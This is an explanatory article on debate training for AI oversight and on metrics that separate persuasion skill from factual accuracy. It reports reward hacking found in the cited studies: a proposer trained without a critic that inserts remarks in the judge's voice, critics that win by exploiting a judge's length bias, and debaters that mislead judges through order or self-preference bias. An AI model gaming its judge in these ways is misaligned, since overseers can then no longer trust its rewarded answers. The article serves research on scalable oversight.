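# Persuasion skill in language models trained by adversarial argument, and how to measure it apart from factual accuracy

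## What debate training is and what it might teach

In AI safety research, debate is a way of training language models by having two of them argue against each other. A judge, either a person or another model, reads the exchange and decides who won. Training then makes the winning kind of argument more likely next time, without checking whether the winner was right. Supporters of the method hope that true claims are easier to defend, so that a model which gets better at winning also gets better at giving true answers. But the model is rewarded for convincing the judge, which it could learn to do without becoming more accurate. Arcadia Alignment, a research group that published a study of debate training in 2026, worries that on questions which are hard to verify, models will become compelling faster than they become accurate.

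### One debate, from opening to verdict

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) introduced the method and illustrated it with a question about where to go on vacation. Two debaters, Alice and Bob, try to persuade a human judge. Alice proposes Alaska. The judge cannot tell whether that is a good answer, because a better destination might exist. Bob says Bali is better, and a judge who stopped here would side with him because Bali sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. The judge had not thought of passports and now leans towards Alaska. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If the trip is a month away and Alice has no answer, Bob wins.

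The debate followed a single line of argument and left out almost everything else about beaches, prices or the weather in February. Irving and his co-authors intend this, because the judge could never read the full tree of points and counterpoints. A debater who switches answers loses. If Alice had responded to Bali by switching to Hawaii, she would have conceded that Alaska was not the best choice. The debate continues even after the judge feels sure, and stops when one side no longer believes that another statement would change the judge's mind.

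In many recent experiments, the two debaters have different roles. A proposer writes a solution, a critic attacks it, the proposer sometimes gets a rebuttal, and the judge decides whether the solution is correct. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, used this format for mathematics problems at Google DeepMind. They asked a judge model for eight independent votes on each debate. If six votes went to the proposer, it received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25, so any gain for one side was an equal loss for the other.

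### The problem behind the 2018 proposal

Most ways of training a model on human preferences need a person who can either produce a good answer or recognise one. For example, a person can label photographs for a model to imitate. Someone who cannot make an unfamiliar robot do a backflip can still tell a good backflip from a bad one, which is enough to reward the robot. Irving and colleagues were concerned with answers that a person can neither produce nor recognise as good, because the answer is too complicated or its flaw too subtle. A second model could point out the flaw, but its criticism might also be mistaken, so someone has to criticise the criticism, and so on. Debate turns this series of criticisms into a game. They compare it to Go, where a novice cannot judge a single move by a superhuman program, but can count the score if another copy of the program plays the best countermove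 and the two continue to the end.

Debate was proposed as a training method, which people who have only heard of "getting AIs to debate" often miss. One model plays both sides (self-play), so its opponent improves as it does. After training, the model can state its answer without a debate. The developer therefore ultimately wants a model that proposes correct answers, and accurate verdicts during training are a means to that end.

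In the original game, both debaters also choose which answer to argue for, and they may choose the same one, so neither has to lie. Many later experiments instead assigned one debater a true answer and the other a false one, because that makes the results easier to score. The difference matters for studying persuasion because a model that must defend an assigned answer can raise its win rate only by arguing more effectively. If it picks its own answer, it can also win more by being right more often, so a rising win rate may reflect persuasion skill, accuracy or both. Debate training requires that lying be harder than refuting a lie, and Irving and his co-authors left that question to experiment.

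### Consultancy, and giving the debaters an advantage

Experimenters measure what the opponent contributes by comparing debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer unopposed. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) assigned the consultant the correct answer in half the runs and the wrong one in the other half, and let the judge question it. Consultancy is a pessimistic model of ordinary training on human feedback, where a rater sees a response without hearing the case against it.

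*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) removed the judge's questions and added two stronger versions of consultancy. Ensembled consultancy averages the judge's reactions to two separate consultants, one for each answer. Double consultancy shows the judge both sets of speeches together, but neither consultant sees what the other wrote. It differs from debate only in that the consultants can't refute each other, so comparing the two measures the effect of refutation.

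These experiments also need debaters with some advantage over the judge, on questions whose answers the experimenters know. The common solution is information asymmetry, in which the debaters can read a source that the judge cannot see. Irving and his co-authors described it as replacing "thinks better" with "knows more", and tried it on images of handwritten digits. Two players saw the whole image, and one argued for the true digit while the other argued for a false one. The judge, a small image classifier, saw only the six pixels the players chose to reveal. It was right 59.4% of the time on six random pixels and 88.9% of the time on six pixels from a debate. The players chose their moves by searching through possible games, without any training, so the result does not show what debaters learn from training.

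With language models, the hidden source is usually a short story. Khan and colleagues, and later Arnesen and colleagues, gave debaters the text of science-fiction stories and a comprehension question, while the judge saw only the debate and any passages the debaters quoted. Khan and colleagues also used a tool to mark quotations that matched the story word for word, and told the judge to trust only those. Hiding a text is convenient, but it makes the judge's task easier than many real ones, because debaters can show the judge the missing passage, whereas a judge who cannot follow a proof gains less from seeing another line of it. Other experiments therefore rely on a difference in ability between debater and judge. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 debate before human non-experts and weaker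 models, with no hidden text.

### Three ways to make a debater better at winning

Preference training uses pairs of speeches. Arnesen and colleagues started with a model that had already practised on transcripts of earlier debates. At each of the model's turns, they sampled two speeches and continued the debate from both, so a two-turn debate had four possible endings. They scored each speech by the judge's average confidence in the debater's side across the endings that followed it. Each two-turn debate gave one pair of openings and two pairs of follow-ups, one for each opening. Direct preference optimisation then adjusted the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the higher-scoring speech in each pair more probable, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model.

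Reinforcement learning doesn't use these pairs. In each of many rounds, the model argues and receives a reward, and training adjusts its weights to make highly rewarded behaviour more frequent. Each round starts from the behaviour that the last one strengthened, so a model can gradually learn to produce something it would almost never have produced at the start. Kenton and colleagues trained one model in both roles at once and kept the judge fixed.

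In best-of-N selection, the experimenter samples N arguments from an ordinary model and keeps the one that scores highest with the judge, or with a stand-in for the judge, without changing the model's weights. This is simple for one speech but takes many model calls for a whole debate. Arcadia Alignment sampled 50 solutions to a problem, 50 critiques of each solution and, in one version, 20 rebuttals to each critique. That version needs about 52,500 calls to the debater model per problem. The method let them vary the selection pressure on the proposer and the critic separately, without training either.

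Selection is a limited substitute for training because it rarely finds tricks that the model rarely uses. Suppose a rhetorical trick appears in one speech out of 20 and the judge always prefers speeches that use it. With 16 samples, the chance that at least one contains the trick is 1 − 0.95^16, or about 56%, so most selected speeches will use it. If the trick appears in one speech out of 10,000, selection finds it only about 0.16% of the time, though reinforcement learning could in principle make it common. Arcadia Alignment note that selection also treats every question separately, so it cannot show whether a model would learn one trick that fools the judge on every question.

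### What would count as learning to persuade

"The model became more persuasive" can mean that it wins more debates when defending the same side. The side has to be held fixed because some answers are easier to defend than others. To test this, the trained and untrained models must debate the same opponents on the same questions, with each question debated twice and the sides swapped. Arnesen and colleagues did this. They estimate that the model won 31% of its debates against the other versions before preference training and 67% after it, and the final version beat the starting one 82.5% of the time. This is good evidence that the model got better at winning, at least with the judge they used in training.

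A model's win rate against a copy of itself can't be used to measure its improvement, because both sides improve together. Kenton and colleagues therefore had versions from different points in training play each other. The critic's win rate against a fixed proposer rose over roughly the first quarter of training, and the proposer's win rate against a fixed critic rose until about 40% of the way through. The proposer's gain is hard to interpret because the proposer was also learning mathematics, and some of its extra wins came from correct solutions. The critic's gain is closer to a measure of persuasion, though a critic can win by finding real errors as well as by inventing them.

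A different claim is that training produces tactics that were absent or rare before. Win rates cannot settle this, because a model may win more by using its old tactics more consistently. Researchers have to give the model the same questions before and after training and check both sets of transcripts against a fixed list of tactics. They also have to adjust for length, since a longer speech has room for more of everything. A comparison model trained without an opponent helps show whether a tactic comes from debate or from any training that rewards approval. In the experiment by Arnesen and colleagues, the fully trained debater's speeches contained 96% more quoted words than the starting model's, while the trained consultant used 70% fewer, a drop that was barely statistically significant. Kenton and colleagues saw their proposer, when trained without a critic, begin to insert remarks in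 the voice of the judge. Nearly every solution contained such an impersonation by 60% of the way through training. Quoting a source and impersonating the judge are both learned tactics, so finding that a tactic is new does not tell us much about whether it is good.

Finally, the gain may or may not carry over to judges and tasks that were not used in training. A model that has only learned the quirks of one judge has learned something narrower than persuasion. Arnesen and colleagues showed their debates to GPT-4o, which they had not trained as a judge. Across versions of the debater, its verdicts had a correlation of 0.98 with those of the training judge, compared with 0.51 for the consultants. This favours debate, though both judges were OpenAI models of the GPT-4 generation and may share weaknesses. A high correlation also shows only that the two judges rank the debaters similarly, and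 the gain could still be smaller with the new judge. Outside debate, *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) reports that a model trained by reinforcement learning to persuade in ordinary conversation also succeeded with listener models that were not used in training. Less is known about transfer to new tasks, because Arnesen and colleagues trained and tested their debaters only on reading comprehension, and Kenton and colleagues only on mathematics.

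### Persuasive, correct and well reasoned

Winning a debate, being right and arguing well are separate achievements. Suppose that a gardener stole the household silver. One debater correctly accuses him, but only on the grounds that the silver vanished the week after he arrived, which doesn't show that he took it. The other debater accuses the cook because the cabinet was locked and hadn't been forced, and the only known key hung in the kitchen. That is good reasoning from what the debaters knew, even though the cook is innocent. Either debater could persuade the judge and win.

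Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*. They generated debates about detective stories with known culprits, then rewrote one side's arguments to include logical fallacies, needless jargon, extra length or a strong early framing. The altered side sometimes accused the culprit and sometimes an innocent suspect. Among 369 human judges, the alterations moved verdicts towards the altered side by 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimate for fallacies alone was 7.1 points, but its interval included zero, so the pooled estimate is the one to rely on. It probably overstates the effect of an arbitrary rhetorical trick, because Liu and colleagues kept only debates in which the alteration had already swayed at least one of six model judges. The experimenters also asked for these devices; no model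 had learned them through training.

More persuasive arguments can also be rated lower in quality when a question has no correct answer. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, had models debate moral dilemmas and contested opinions. The models won more often when they defended the position they already favoured. Yet when another model compared their arguments in pairs, it rated the ones for the opposite position higher, especially for clarity and relevance. Language models made both judgments and either could be wrong, so the quality ratings are not necessarily more accurate than the debate verdicts.

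The rules of a debate can also separate correctness from sound reasoning. Kenton and colleagues told their judge to rule on the proposer's final answer and ignore the reasoning behind it. Under that rule, a proposer who reaches the right number through a flawed derivation should win, even if the critic exposes the mistake.

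## Measures that keep persuasion and correctness apart

Experimenters can measure how persuasive a debater is from the judge's verdicts alone, but to measure correctness they must also know the right answers. Papers on debate report many statistics computed from these verdicts and answers, and most of them can rise or fall for reasons unrelated to persuasion skill.

### Win rates and ratings

A debater's win rate is the share of its debates in which the judge chose its answer. Khan and colleagues averaged this rate over both assignments of sides, and called a debater more persuasive than its opponent if the average was above 50%. The calculation doesn't use the correct answers, so a developer could also apply it to questions that nobody can answer yet.

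Papers define win rate in slightly different ways, so their figures are not directly comparable. Suppose the judge is 90% confident in a debater's answer when it defends one side of a question and 30% confident when it defends the other. Khan and colleagues would count one win and one loss. Arnesen and colleagues would average the judge's confidence over both debates, which gives 60%, and record a win. Kenton and colleagues use the share of eight votes that went to the proposer.

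Win rates also depend on how readily the judge agrees with anyone. Before Arnesen and colleagues trained their consultants, an unmodified GPT-4-Turbo judge already agreed with the consultant 72% of the time, although the consultant was right in only half the cases. Over 100 consultancies, even if such a judge accepted all 50 correct answers, it would also accept 22 wrong ones, so its accuracy cannot exceed 78%. The 72% therefore reflects the judge's tendency to agree rather than the consultant's skill. Partly for this reason, they retrained the judge on human verdicts before using it.

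The strength of the opponents matters too, since 70% against weak debaters may be a poorer result than 55% against strong ones. Ratings correct for this. The Elo system, which comes from chess, gives each debater a number E such that

P(1 beats 2) = 1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400))

Equal ratings give each side a 50% chance. A lead of 100 points gives 64%, and a lead of 400 points gives odds of ten to one. The Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians use for paired comparisons of any kind, gives each debater a strength r such that

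P(1 beats 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

Elo and Bradley-Terry ratings use the same model on different scales. Setting r = E × ln(10)/400 converts an Elo rating E to a Bradley-Terry rating r, so one Bradley-Terry unit equals about 174 Elo points. On both scales, only differences between ratings have meaning, and the experimenter chooses where to put zero. Khan and colleagues set Claude 2.1's rating to zero.

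A Bradley-Terry model, which gives each debater a single strength rating, fits the results for the trained and untrained versions of Arnesen and colleagues' debater well. The debater's estimated win rate against an average opponent was 31% before preference training and 67% after it. These rates correspond to strengths of −0.80 and 0.71, a gap of 1.51 units or about 262 Elo points. With that gap, the trained version should beat the untrained one in 82% of their debates, and it actually won 82.5%. The agreement is partly built in, because the same debates were used to estimate the ratings.

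Ratings also save computation. If each of 20 debaters met every other, the tournament would take 190 matches. Khan and colleagues used a Swiss tournament, which pairs debaters with similar records in each round, and needed 40 matches. They chose the ratings that minimised the squared difference between predicted and actual win rates.

Ratings place skill on a single scale, so they cannot reproduce results in which A usually beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Debate training could plausibly produce such a cycle, because a critic may learn to defeat the current proposer while forgetting how to defeat an earlier one. Kenton and colleagues saw no clear cycles when they matched earlier versions against later ones.

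A rating also depends on the judges who produced it. Khan and colleagues showed people arguments from two of their weaker debaters, which model judges had rated at 79 and −60. A 139-point gap implies that the higher-rated debater should win 69% of the time, but the results with human judges were very similar for both.

### Persuasiveness and truth advantage when sides are assigned

If the experimenters assign the answers, they can compute one win rate for the debates in which a model defended the correct answer and another for those in which it defended the wrong one. Call these c and w. With equal numbers of debates on each side,

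persuasiveness = (c + w)/2

truth advantage = c − w

When a model's win rate rises, its truth advantage can shrink or grow. Suppose a model debates a fixed opponent and, before training, wins 80% of the time on the correct side and 50% on the wrong side. If it wins 90% and 72% after training, its persuasiveness (the average of the two rates) rises from 65% to 81%, but its truth advantage (the difference between them) falls from 30 points to 18, because training helped it more on the wrong side. If it instead wins 95% and 60%, its persuasiveness still rises, to 77.5%, and its truth advantage grows to 35 points.

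The judge in these debates is right when the model wins on the correct side or loses on the wrong side, so judge accuracy is (c + 1 − w)/2, or 50% plus half the truth advantage. In the first example, accuracy drops from 65% to 59%.

In self-play, a model debates a copy of itself, so whenever the copy on the correct side wins, the copy on the wrong side loses. If c is the win rate on the correct side and w is the win rate on the wrong side, then w = 1 − c. Persuasiveness is therefore always 50%, and judge accuracy equals c. For this reason, Khan and colleagues and Arnesen and colleagues measure persuasiveness in cross-play, where different models debate each other, and judge accuracy in self-play.

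The apparent size of a change in truth advantage depends on the scale. Win rates can't exceed 100%, so a model that improves equally on both sides against a fixed opponent will eventually show a shrinking percentage gap. In the example, the gap between win rates of 80% and 50% is 241 Elo points, and the later gap between 90% and 72% is 218. The gap therefore shrank by about a tenth on the Elo scale, compared with two fifths in percentage points. Most of the percentage-point fall comes from the model becoming much stronger than its opponent. The judge is still wrong more often, which is what matters to someone relying on its verdicts, but the example is weak evidence that training made the truth less useful in argument.

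Khan and colleagues avoid this problem by giving each debater two ratings, one for the correct side (E^C) and one for the wrong side (E^I). When debater 1 has the correct answer, its chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^((E₂^I − E₁^C)/400))

The difference between a debater's two ratings is its truth advantage in Elo points. This difference also predicts judge accuracy in self-play. With a difference of 100 points, the judge should pick the right answer 64% of the time.

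Truth advantage can rise simply because models concede when they have to defend a false answer. Khan and colleagues point out that if the wrong side always conceded, judge accuracy would be 100% but the protocol would be useless. They therefore recommend optimising debaters for Elo rating rather than judge accuracy. A model that concedes has a low win rate on the wrong side, so it scores lower on persuasiveness even though its truth advantage is high.

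Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, used a different rating for truth. They rate two debating strategies as a team, according to whether the judge reached the right answer, and let the difficulty of the question take the place of an opponent:

P(judge is right) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_question − R_team)/400))

This measure allows a fair comparison between teams that faced different questions. It cannot distinguish a team in which both sides argued well from one in which the wrong side barely argued its case. It therefore measures how useful the whole exchange was, while the ordinary Elo rating measures individual persuasion skill.

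### Four counts when the proposer chooses its answer

A proposer that writes its own solution has no assigned side, so the experimenters sort its proposals by correctness afterwards. The judge accepts some correct proposals (true positives, TP) and rejects the rest (false negatives, FN). It also accepts some wrong proposals (false positives, FP) and rejects the rest (true negatives, TN). Every measure in the table below is calculated from these four counts.

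The figures are invented, and each column describes 100 proposals. At the start, 60 proposals are correct, and the judge accepts 48 of those and 12 of the wrong ones. In the next column, the proposer has learned to exploit the judge without getting better at the task. There are still 60 correct proposals, but the judge accepts 57 of them and 32 of the wrong ones. In the last column, the proposer has improved, but the critic has learned to exploit the judge. There are 70 correct proposals, and the judge accepts only 21 of them and 3 of the wrong ones.

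| Measure | Formula | Start | Proposer exploits judge | Critic exploits judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal accuracy | (TP + FN) / all | 60% | 60% | 70% |
| Proposer's win rate | (TP + FP) / all | 60% | 89% | 24% |
| Judge accuracy | (TP + TN) / all | 76% | 65% | 48% |
| Correct proposals rejected | FN / (TP + FN) | 20% | 5% | 70% |
| Wrong proposals accepted | FP / (FP + TN) | 30% | 80% | 10% |
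| Gap between acceptance rates | TP / (TP + FN) − FP / (FP + TN) | 50 points | 15 points | 20 points |
| Macro-F1 | mean of the two F1 scores | 0.75 | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| MCC | given below | 0.50 | 0.23 | 0.21 |

The proposer's win rate rises by 29 points in the first case, even though the proposals have not improved, and falls by 36 points in the second, where they have. Judge accuracy falls in both cases, which is a reasonable warning about the judge but a poor guide to the proposer. Someone who saw only judge accuracy drop from 76% to 48% might stop the second training run, although it was producing a better proposer.

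The developer ultimately wants to raise proposal accuracy, but this metric does not measure persuasion and can rise through ordinary practice at the task. To attribute the improvement to the critic, the experimenters need a comparison run that trains the same proposer without a critic.

The two error rates show whether the proposer or the critic is exploiting the judge. A proposer that has learned to mislead raises the share of wrong proposals that the judge accepts, and a critic that has learned to mislead raises the share of correct proposals that it rejects. Either rate alone is easy to keep low, since a judge that accepts everything never rejects a correct proposal. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, argue that accepting a wrong answer during training teaches the model that flawed reasoning is fine, while rejecting a correct one only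 withholds a reward. That seems right when rejections are occasional, but at the 70% rate in the last column, most correct proposals would go unrewarded.

Macro-F1 gives equal weight to recognising correct and wrong proposals. The F1 score for correct proposals is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), the score for wrong ones is 2TN / (2TN + FP + FN), and macro-F1 is their average. Elasky and colleagues chose it because accuracy overstates how well a judge performs when it defaults to one verdict. Claude Opus 4.6, one of their debaters, solved 60.5% of a set of visual logic puzzles by itself. If its answers in a debate were correct at the same rate, a judge that accepted every answer would be 60.5% accurate but have a macro-F1 of only 0.38.

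Macro-F1 favours judges with balanced verdicts, even if those verdicts are random. Suppose half of the proposals are correct. A judge that accepts half of them by tossing a coin scores 0.50, and one that accepts 90% at random scores 0.40, though neither can tell correct proposals from incorrect ones. A protocol can therefore improve macro-F1 just by making a judge that accepts too many proposals accept fewer.

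The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is zero for both of these random judges. It is the correlation between the verdict and the truth:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

The judge's MCC equals 1 if every verdict is right and −1 if every verdict is wrong. At the start of the example, it is (48 × 28 − 12 × 12) / √(60 × 60 × 40 × 40), or 1,200 / 2,400 = 0.50. Kenton and colleagues chose MCC because it uses all four counts and responds to exploitation by either player. They treat a decline in the judge's MCC during training as their working definition of reward hacking. However, MCC doesn't show which player caused the decline. In the example, the values 0.23 and 0.21 are nearly the same, although opposite players caused them.

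MCC can also decline without any exploitation. Suppose the proposer improves from 60 correct answers to 90, while the judge from the start of the example still accepts 80% of correct proposals and 30% of wrong ones. Correct answers then make up 18 of the judge's 25 rejections, and its MCC drops from 0.50 to 0.35. The gap between its acceptance rates stays at 50 points. That gap, which statisticians call Youden's J, is the counterpart of truth advantage for a proposer that picks its own answers, and is worth reporting next to MCC whenever proposal accuracy changes a lot. For the proposer of Kenton and colleagues, which went from roughly 65% correct to 75%, the same effect would lower MCC by only about 0.03.

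### The share of the gap to ground-truth training

In mathematics or programming, experimenters can also train a proposer directly on the ground truth, with an automatic answer checker in place of the judge. This gives an approximate ceiling. Training against the judge without a critic gives a baseline, and the share of the gap recovered is

(accuracy with debate − baseline) / (accuracy with ground truth − baseline)

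Kenton and colleagues measured peak accuracies of 72.63% for the baseline, 74.74% with debate and 77.30% with the answer checker. Debate therefore recovered 2.11 of the 4.67 percentage points between the baseline and the answer checker, or about 45%. That percentage sounds larger than the improvement, and because the gap is small, slight changes in accuracy alter it considerably. If debate's true accuracy were 73.69%, the lower end of its 95% interval, and the other figures stayed the same, the share would be 23%. The answer checker's accuracy, used here as the ceiling, also came from a single training run.

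All three figures are peaks, so the ratio leaves out what happens if training continues too long. Finding the peak also requires labels that a real user of debate would lack. Kenton and colleagues consider it more important that accuracy held up under debate but declined in the baseline.

Researchers compute a similar ratio for judges, and it is easy to confuse with this one. In the story experiment by Khan and colleagues, model judges scored 48% without help, about 76% after a debate and 92.5% when they could read the story. Debate closed 62% of the gap between the first and last scores. That figure measures the accuracy of the judges' verdicts on assigned answers, and the experiment did not train a proposer.

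### Order bias in model judges

All of these measures take the judge's verdicts as given, but model judges have preferences unrelated to the arguments. The best-documented is a preference for whichever text is in a particular position.

*Reliability without Validity* (2026) gave judges pairs of answers to chat questions in both orders and measured how far each judge's preference for one position departed from an even split. The departure was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 12.5 for the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash and 19.2 for the small model Qwen 3 8B, which chose one position about 69% of the time. Reasoning and frontier models generally had less order bias than small or low-cost ones, but Gemini 3.1 Pro was still at 3.8 points, and GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 were at 5 points or more, although the researchers had predicted that both would stay below 5. Debate experiments often use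 small, cheap judges to imitate a weak supervisor, and these are the models with the largest order bias.

The direction of a model's order bias can also change from one task to another. *BayesJudge* (2026) had three models compare summaries in both orders. Among the cases where the order affected the result, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the later summary both times in 794 of 908 and the earlier one both times in only one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was more even, choosing the later summary in 68 of 142 cases and the earlier in 38. GPT-4o-mini chose the later summary in 273 of 329 cases, but in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) it favoured the answer it saw first on 21 of 29 questions. Experimenters therefore cannot measure a model's order bias on one task and use that figure to correct its results on another.

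An average can also hide order bias. GPT-4.1-mini favoured the first answer on 17 of the same 29 questions, which is compatible with chance, yet *The Coin Flip Judge?* reports a significant order effect on 24 of the 29 questions for both judges. If a judge leans towards the first answer on some questions and the second on others, the biases cancel in the average but still distort individual verdicts. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, distinguishes overall favouritism towards a position from consistency, which is whether a verdict stays the same when the answers swap places. It also reports that order bias is strongest when the two answers are close in quality. Two copies of one model will often produce closely matched speeches, so self-play is particularly exposed to this bias.

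Researchers usually control for order effects by judging each transcript twice, with the debaters in both orders, and averaging the verdicts. Arnesen and colleagues randomised the order instead, which removes the average advantage with half as many judgements but leaves more noise in each verdict. Discarding low-confidence verdicts is not a substitute, because Khan and colleagues found cases in which GPT-4-Turbo was over 98% confident in a verdict and reversed it when the answers swapped positions.

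The order bias can also be estimated along with the ratings. *DIAL* (2026) describes versions of the Bradley-Terry model that include display order. The simplest version adds a constant b to the strength of whoever appears first. If a debater wins 80% of the time when shown first and 50% when shown second, then the difference in strength, r₁ − r₂, and b both equal 0.69, and the debater would win 67% of the time before a judge with no order bias. Plain averaging gives 65%, which is close enough for most purposes.

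An experiment with assigned answers needs to swap both the answers and the order on the page. Swapping the answers removes the advantage of having the easier case, and swapping the order removes the effect of a judge favouring one position. Neither swap helps when speakers take turns and one always has the last word, because the transcript makes no sense if a reply comes before the speech it answers. Simultaneous speeches, which Khan, Arnesen and Elasky and their colleagues all used, solve this for later rounds. A critic still has to speak after the proposal, so its win rate includes any advantage of going last.

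### Length

Judges also tend to favour longer arguments. Khan and colleagues asked the same debaters for arguments of 100, 200 and 300 words, and their Elo ratings rose with the word count. In early experiments without a word limit, Kenton and colleagues found that the critic's responses grew much longer during training and that it soon won on almost every problem. They attribute this to the judge's bias towards length. Their result is from 2026 and used a Gemini 2.5 judge, so the problem is not limited to the models of 2023.

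*Reliability without Validity* uses a common statistic, the correlation between the difference in the arguments' lengths and the verdict. This is only a rough measure of bias, since a longer argument may win because it contains more evidence. To isolate the effect of length, an experimenter has to add words without adding content, as Liu and colleagues did in one of their alterations to debates about detective stories.

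Word limits remove most of the opportunity to persuade through length. Khan and colleagues requested 100 words per speech and, because models often miss their target, discarded any speech outside 70 to 150 words. They also gave consultants twice as many words per speech as debaters. The judge therefore read at most 900 words over three rounds in either protocol, so debate could not win merely by supplying more text. Kenton and colleagues subtracted reward from critiques that exceeded a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words. They acknowledge that this has a drawback, because a critic may need more room to explain a subtle error, and a tight limit may favour whichever side has the simpler argument.

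Debate also uses more computation than a single answer, which alone could improve results. Arcadia Alignment controlled for this by letting a proposer without an opponent think for as many tokens as the longest debate contained. Debate kept its advantage on programming problems and visual puzzles, but not on formal proofs, where the extra thinking helped more.

### Self-preference and unfamiliar judges

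A judge may also favour text that it wrote itself. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) summarises evidence for this self-preference and a possible explanation: models may prefer any text they find predictable, and they find their own text the most predictable. If so, the bias would extend to related models with a similar style. The size of self-preference in recent judges is less well established than that of order bias. In Khan and colleagues' tournament, changing the judge altered some of the rankings, but judges did not clearly favour debaters built on the same model as themselves.

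Measuring self-preference requires at least two judges. If model A wins 60% of its debates against model B when A judges and 52% when an unrelated model judges, the 8-point difference is a first estimate of A's self-preference. It may be too high, because A could be better than the other judge at recognising good arguments of the kind it makes. Comparing only debates in which both models defended correct answers, or both defended wrong ones, removes part of that ambiguity.

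In self-play, the same model writes both sides, so a judge's self-preference largely cancels out, but blind spots shared by the debater and the judge remain. If the two learned from similar data, they may accept the same fallacy, so the critic will not raise it and the judge will not notice it. Elasky and colleagues matched the debater with a judge from its own family in all five pairings, and Kenton and colleagues used Gemini models for both roles. Arcadia Alignment used a stronger design on this point, testing Claude debaters with Qwen, DeepSeek and Gemma judges.

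Testing a debater on new questions is not enough to show whether it has learned only the quirks of its training judge. Kenton and colleagues found that a proposer trained without a critic earned rising rewards on questions it had never seen, while its accuracy on them declined. They suggest that a judge's exploitable errors are similar from question to question, whereas mathematical skills are more specific. A trick that exploits these errors still works on new questions and may fail only with a new judge.

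The natural test is to show the same transcripts to the training judge and a new judge. Suppose training raises a debater's win rate from 50% to 80% with the training judge, and from 50% to 62% with the new one. Then 12 of the 30 points, or 40% of the gain, have carried over. The other 18 points may not all come from exploiting the training judge, because a less attentive judge gives noisier verdicts, which pull every win rate towards 50%. Choosing a new judge that is at least as accurate as the training judge on debates from before training helps with this problem.

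### Tasks with room to improve, and labels that are right

If a proposer already solves nearly every problem, debate training cannot improve its answers much, and its critic can win only by attacking correct solutions. The experiment will then show plenty of judge exploitation and little gain in accuracy because the task was too easy. Debate also has little to add if the judge already classifies almost all proposals correctly without hearing a critic. Kenton and colleagues therefore chose problems that the judge model solved about 66% of the time on its own, and that the proposer initially solved slightly less often.

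Such tasks are getting harder to find. Elasky and colleagues surveyed the available benchmarks and found that most were either saturated or had unreliable labels. They settled on 976 programming problems with improved test cases and 120 visual logic puzzles.

Wrong labels distort the results most when most proposals are correct. Suppose 90 out of 100 proposals are right and a random 5% of the labels are wrong. About 14 proposals will be labelled wrong, and about 4.5 of those will actually be correct. A perfect judge would then appear to accept almost a third of all wrong answers, and an honest proposer would look like a successful manipulator. Khan and colleagues checked their story questions unusually strictly. They required every annotator with unlimited time to read the story to choose the labelled answer and agree that the question was unambiguous. To keep the questions difficult, they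 also required that fewer than half of the annotators who had only 45 seconds with the story got the answer right.

Even with good labels, a large number of debates can make results look more precise than they are. Twenty debates about one hard problem are not independent observations, because the problem's difficulty affects them all. Kenton and colleagues calculated a 99.87% probability that debate had a higher peak accuracy than the baseline, but warn that this is overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at a question as independent. Arcadia Alignment resampled whole questions first, then the solutions and critiques within them, and got intervals too wide to tell whether optimising the critic had helped.

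## Theoretical arguments on whether winning favours the truth

Irving and colleagues claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and the hope that winners will tend to be right rests on this claim. They illustrate it with a game in which two people can see a photograph of a cat and the judge cannot. Alice says that the photograph shows a cat and that a small rectangle contains the cat's green eye. Bob has to argue that it shows a dog, so he says the green is a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Each lie commits Bob to more lies about the surroundings, until the two disagree about a single pixel, which Alice is allowed to reveal. They played this game informally and found lying extremely difficult.

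Alice's advantage depends on the judge ruling for her once she exposes one false statement by Bob, even if he also made better ones. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that people may find this rule unintuitive, and that a judge may still believe Bob's most moving point after Alice has refuted a duller one. A judge who does that rewards persuasion skill unrelated to the truth.

### What the complexity result proves

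Irving and colleagues made the claim more precise with computational complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them. They replaced the human judge with an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. On its own, such a judge can solve the problems in the class P. If a debater shows it a solution, it can also handle problems in NP, whose solutions are easy to check but may be hard to find, as in a sudoku. When an opponent can reply, Alice wins if she has a statement x that survives every possible reply y:

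∃x ∀y: H(q, x, y) = 1

Here q is the question and H is the judge's verdict, which is 1 if Alice wins. Each further statement adds another "there exists" or "for all", which allows the debate to settle harder problems. If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question, perfect play settles every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if the computation takes exponential time.

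Counting primes shows how debate can favour the truth. There are 25 primes below 100, but suppose Alice claims 26. She has to split her total between two ranges, and says there are 15 below 50 and 11 from 50 to 99. Bob challenges the 11, which is one too many. She splits it into 6 from 50 to 74 and 5 from 75 to 99, and he challenges the 5. After at most seven splits, Alice is defending a false claim about one number, perhaps that 91 is prime, and the judge can check that 91 = 7 × 13. Counting the primes up to 2^100, or about 10^30, would take only roughly 100 splits. The judge only adds up Alice's counts and tests one number, so the debaters' eloquence doesn't affect the result.

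Bob, however, has to know which half contains the false count. He can count the primes below 100 himself, but counting those up to 10^30 would take computing power that no real debater has.

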